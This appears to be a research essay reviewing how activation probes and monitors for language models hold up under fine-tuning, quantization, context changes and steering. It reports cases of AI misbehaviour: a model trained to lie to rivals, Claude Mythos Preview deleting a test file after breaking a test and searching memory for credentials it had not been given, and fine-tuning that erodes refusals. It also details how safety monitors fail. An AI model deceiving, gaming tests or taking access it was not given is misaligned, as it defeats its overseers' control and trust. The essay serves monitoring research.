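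As a positive control, the auditor tested a refusal direction on harmful and harmless prompts that shared the same trigger words. The direction's AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a baseline that used only text statistics. Ablating the direction lowered the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while ablating a random direction changed it by 2 points. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate to 98%, but subtracting it changed the rate by only 18 points, about as much as a perpendicular control did. The direction therefore did not get the audit's strongest rating, which required it to beat the controls both when added and when subtracted.

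The audit also covered published deception probes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The probes beat a surface baseline on new data, but the auditor found no published experiment that intervened on them and judged the evidence insufficient. That is a fair judgment of whether the probes found a cause of deception, but it doesn't measure how many deceptive answers they catch.

### Why a causal signal might last longer

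The expectation that causal signals persist comes from research on distribution shift, a change in the data between training and use. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a shift that changes how a disease produces a symptom, so that the symptom can no longer reveal the disease. Invariant causal prediction therefore looks for causal mechanisms that such shifts do not change. Its guarantee does not cover interventions that affect the target itself.

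There is some evidence that this works on ordinary tabular data. *CAFE* (2026) describes a method that uses approximate causal structure to construct features for a classifier. Under controlled shifts, the method's performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. Those shifts preserved the causal mechanisms by design, which favours causal features. But the method also kept 91% to 95% of its performance when the data came from another state or a later year.

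However, *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a correlation produced by a common cause can be highly stable, as long as both causal links hold in every setting. Causal relationships can themselves be unstable.

Fine-tuning a model can also alter the mechanism that produces the behaviour a monitor predicts. This is an intervention on the target, which the theory explicitly excludes. For example, suppose a monitor predicts the three-number model's answer, and later training changes only how the model computes its output. The table gives the AUROC of each signal for the answer.

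| Output after training | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| h2 + h3 (unchanged) | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| h1 + h3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| −h2 + h3 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the model still uses h2 but now gives the opposite answer, so a monitor based on h2 gets every pair wrong. Both signals still predict the truth of the statement as well as before, because the hidden states have not changed. So whether a signal still works depends on what the monitor is supposed to predict.

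### Truth probes that reverse in some contexts

The same reversal occurs in a language model when the context changes but the weights don't. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the false one.

Suppose we fit a truth probe only on conversations with allies. There, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the labels cannot determine which of them the probe has learned. With rivals, the two are always opposite, and for any probe

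AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing the two kinds. By the identity above, the ally-fitted probe predicted the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. It could therefore monitor what the model would say almost perfectly, but its sign would have to be reversed before it could monitor what was true.

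These reversals don't always happen. In two models that learned to give every rival the same answer, probes fitted on ally data scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The truth direction that Tiwari and colleagues analyzed also still separated true from false statements under deceptive instructions. The method that produced it fits the hidden states to both truth and negation, then keeps only the part that corresponds to truth.

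Steering experiments can help test whether a causal signal makes a better monitor. Jayabahu first added small multiples of the mixed-fit direction to the hidden state, up to 8.6% of its typical length. The reward-trained model still gave rivals no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at any strength. A version that was only instructed to deceive answered rivals truthfully 21.4% to 22.6% of the time, close to its usual rate.

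Stronger pushes had some effect on the instructed version. The table compares pushes of 69% of the typical length at layer 32, on the 504 rival conversations where the true bit was 1.

| Direction | Truthful answers, negative push | Truthful answers, positive push |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on allies | 81 | 432 |
| Fitted on both | 185 | 264 |

The direction that failed as a truth detector moved the answers more, so choosing a truth monitor by causal effect would have selected the wrong probe. The experiment does not establish that either direction represents truth in the model's computation, since a push towards the answer 1 would produce the same pattern. When Jayabahu ablated the direction, the model's behaviour did not change. This is not evidence that the model ignores the bit, because a new probe still recovered it perfectly.

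The mixed-fit probe may have succeeded by detecting a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on that version was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. But a probe fitted on the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 on this version, so good separation in one task was a poor guide to another task with the same label.

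More testing on honest conversations would not have revealed the problem either. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of the instructions given to Llama-3.1-8B and fitted a new ally-only probe for each. With rivals, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a single probe fitted on a separate reference prompt ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For the variant with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but with rivals the new probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the reference probe's was 0.986.

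### What fine-tuning does to a probe

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether harmfulness probes still work after such fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, which gave 138 new versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank before it was fine-tuned on general instructions, but began to outline a plan afterwards.

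The researchers trained probes on the original models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then applied the probes unchanged to the new versions. They took hidden states from the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, which comes just before the reply.

| Measure | End of the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC in any version | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
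| Median share of d′ kept, refusal weakened | 103% | 38% |
| Median share of d′ kept, refusal intact | 101% | 87% |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, refusal weakened | at most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Rank correlation between share of d′ kept and rise in compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |

The probe at the end of the request still detected harmful requests very well, even in a model that complied with 92% of them, so an operator could no longer use it to predict whether the model would refuse. The probe just before the reply was better at predicting refusal. In versions that complied with at least ten harmful requests, its score distinguished the harmful requests they complied with from the ones they refused, with a median AUROC between 0.70 and 0.96 depending on the model.

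These results count against the assumption that a causal signal is more stable. The mean difference just before the reply is essentially the refusal direction, for which there is strong causal evidence, and it kept only 43% of its separation in the versions with weakened refusal. The corresponding direction at the end of the request kept 101%. Cao and colleagues ran no interventions, so the model may also use the signal at the end of the request. But they also fitted a probe for request length, which has no obvious part in refusal. It kept 99% of its separation at the end of the request, but just before the reply it kept 58% in the versions with weakened refusal. In this study, a signal's position was a better guide to its stability than its causal role.

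The near-perfect scores are partly due to the data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On the original models, the probes told requests from unseen sources apart from ordinary requests with AUROCs of only 0.83 to 0.96. In this test, the probe at the end of the request kept a median of 84% of its separation after refusal had weakened.

Other updates did more damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety-related labels in two models and counted how often an update lowered their AUROC by at least 0.05. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused such a drop in about 2% of cases, and fine-tuning in 43% to 54%. The drops were most common for probes that detect personal information (57% of all cases) and least common for those that separate unsafe prompts from safe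 ones that look unsafe (8%). Duan did not test whether the models use any of these signals, so we can't tell from the ranking whether signals that a model uses last longer.

In most of Duan's cases, the information had moved rather than disappeared. New probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a targeted test, a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, fitted without labels, repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Reinforcement learning may cause a deeper change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that training on a coding reward lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, and that the score still fell to 0.792 when the probe was refitted at each stage.

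A monitor's threshold can also stop working while its AUROC holds steady, as the requests missed at the old threshold show. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes model updates after which refitting the probe changed the AUROC by a median of at most 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended rate of false alarms. One check is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many cross the threshold. This flagged 94% of the damaged cases and cleared 89% of the others.

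### Should every monitor pass an ablation test?

A proposal from April 2026 would add a causal check to these measurements. Its author compared directions for refusal in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral models and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama-3. The author reported that every direction could steer the behaviour, but that ablation gave mixed results. In Gemma-2, ablating the logistic-regression direction reduced refusals, while ablating the mean difference raised them by 3 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, ablating the mean difference worked, but ablating the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect. The author reported a similar split after fine-tuning and proposed ablating the monitored direction at every training checkpoint and raising an alarm if the behaviour doesn't change.

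That alarm would often be hard to interpret. In Gemma-2, the author removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes and then recomputed the mean difference. Ablating this new direction lowered refusals by 17 points, so the original ablation failed because the direction was poorly estimated. An ablation can also fail because there are copies of the signal elsewhere in the hidden state. In both cases, the monitor may still detect the behaviour as well as before, and labelled examples from the new checkpoint would test that directly.

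The proposal cites a passage in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview as a concern about deployed probes. In it, Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common during post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The same feature often influenced behaviour differently at different stages of post-training, so it was hard to attribute a change in behaviour simply to a feature becoming more or less active. The passage is not about monitors, but it shows that a feature's causal effect on a behaviour can change, just as its correlation with that behaviour can.

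Bajwa and Poesio tested both roles on the same three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared mean differences, logistic regression and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The table shows results on data unlike the training data. The steering effect is how far the model's own verdict about a text shifts at a steering strength of 2. A strength of 1 equals the normal gap between texts with and without the behaviour.

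| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC | Strongest steering direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | logistic regression | 0.706 | mean difference | 0.35 |
| High-stakes conversations | logistic regression | 0.774 | mean difference | 1.34 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | mean difference, last token | 0.879 | attention probe | 0.77 |

Choosing the direction that steered best would have lowered the AUROC for high-stakes conversations from 0.774 to 0.737, while moving to the new dataset had lowered every probe's AUROC by 0.20 to 0.28. An operator would therefore gain more from testing on realistic conversations than from finding out which direction has the larger effect. High stakes were easiest to detect at layer 20, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10.

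The sycophancy result is less certain. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token direction that detected sycophancy best, so they can't say whether it would also have steered best. They also did not check whether the probes were only detecting that a reply repeated the user's claim.

### Detecting, explaining and intervening

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the uses of a signal.

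| Use | What has to be true | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The signal separates the cases the monitor will meet. | Error rates on realistic labelled data, measured again after each change to the model or its prompts |
| Explaining | The model produces the behaviour by using the signal. | Variation on ordinary inputs, plus removal and replacement tests with controls |
| Intervening | Changing the signal changes the behaviour as intended. | Steered runs that measure the behaviour itself and the side effects at several strengths |

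In the three-number model, h1 is the best detector of truth and h2 explains the answers. h3 works as well as h2 for changing the answers, even though the model never uses h3. Of these three tasks, only explaining the answers requires a signal that the model uses.

The detection-only position is strongest where realistic labels exist, as for harmful requests, and weaker for states of mind such as an intention to deceive or an awareness of being tested, because nobody can label them directly. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe from prompts that did or did not describe a situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with a second tool, which describes hidden states in words. The researchers had no reliable labels to show which tool was right, so they put more trust in the cases that both flagged. Causal tests can help by showing whether a signal affects behaviour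 as its label predicts, but they cannot replace the labels, as the ally-fitted truth probe shows.

Detecting a signal is not enough to explain why a model acted as it did. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file after its own change had broken the test. A tool that describes hidden states in words produced phrases about a grader, although the model never mentioned one while deciding what to do. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden content affected the model's actions, so the finding is evidence that the model represented a grader, but not that it deleted the file because of one.

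Anyone who intervenes on a model has to measure its behaviour, because a change in its verdicts may not carry over to what it does. In the high-stakes test, steering with the mean difference moved the verdict by more than the full normal gap, but a judge model's rating of the conversations rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10.

The strength of the intervention also matters. In another episode, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehaviour more common, while stronger amplification led to refusals instead. An operator who knew only that the feature was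 a cause of the behaviour could not have predicted whether to amplify or suppress it.
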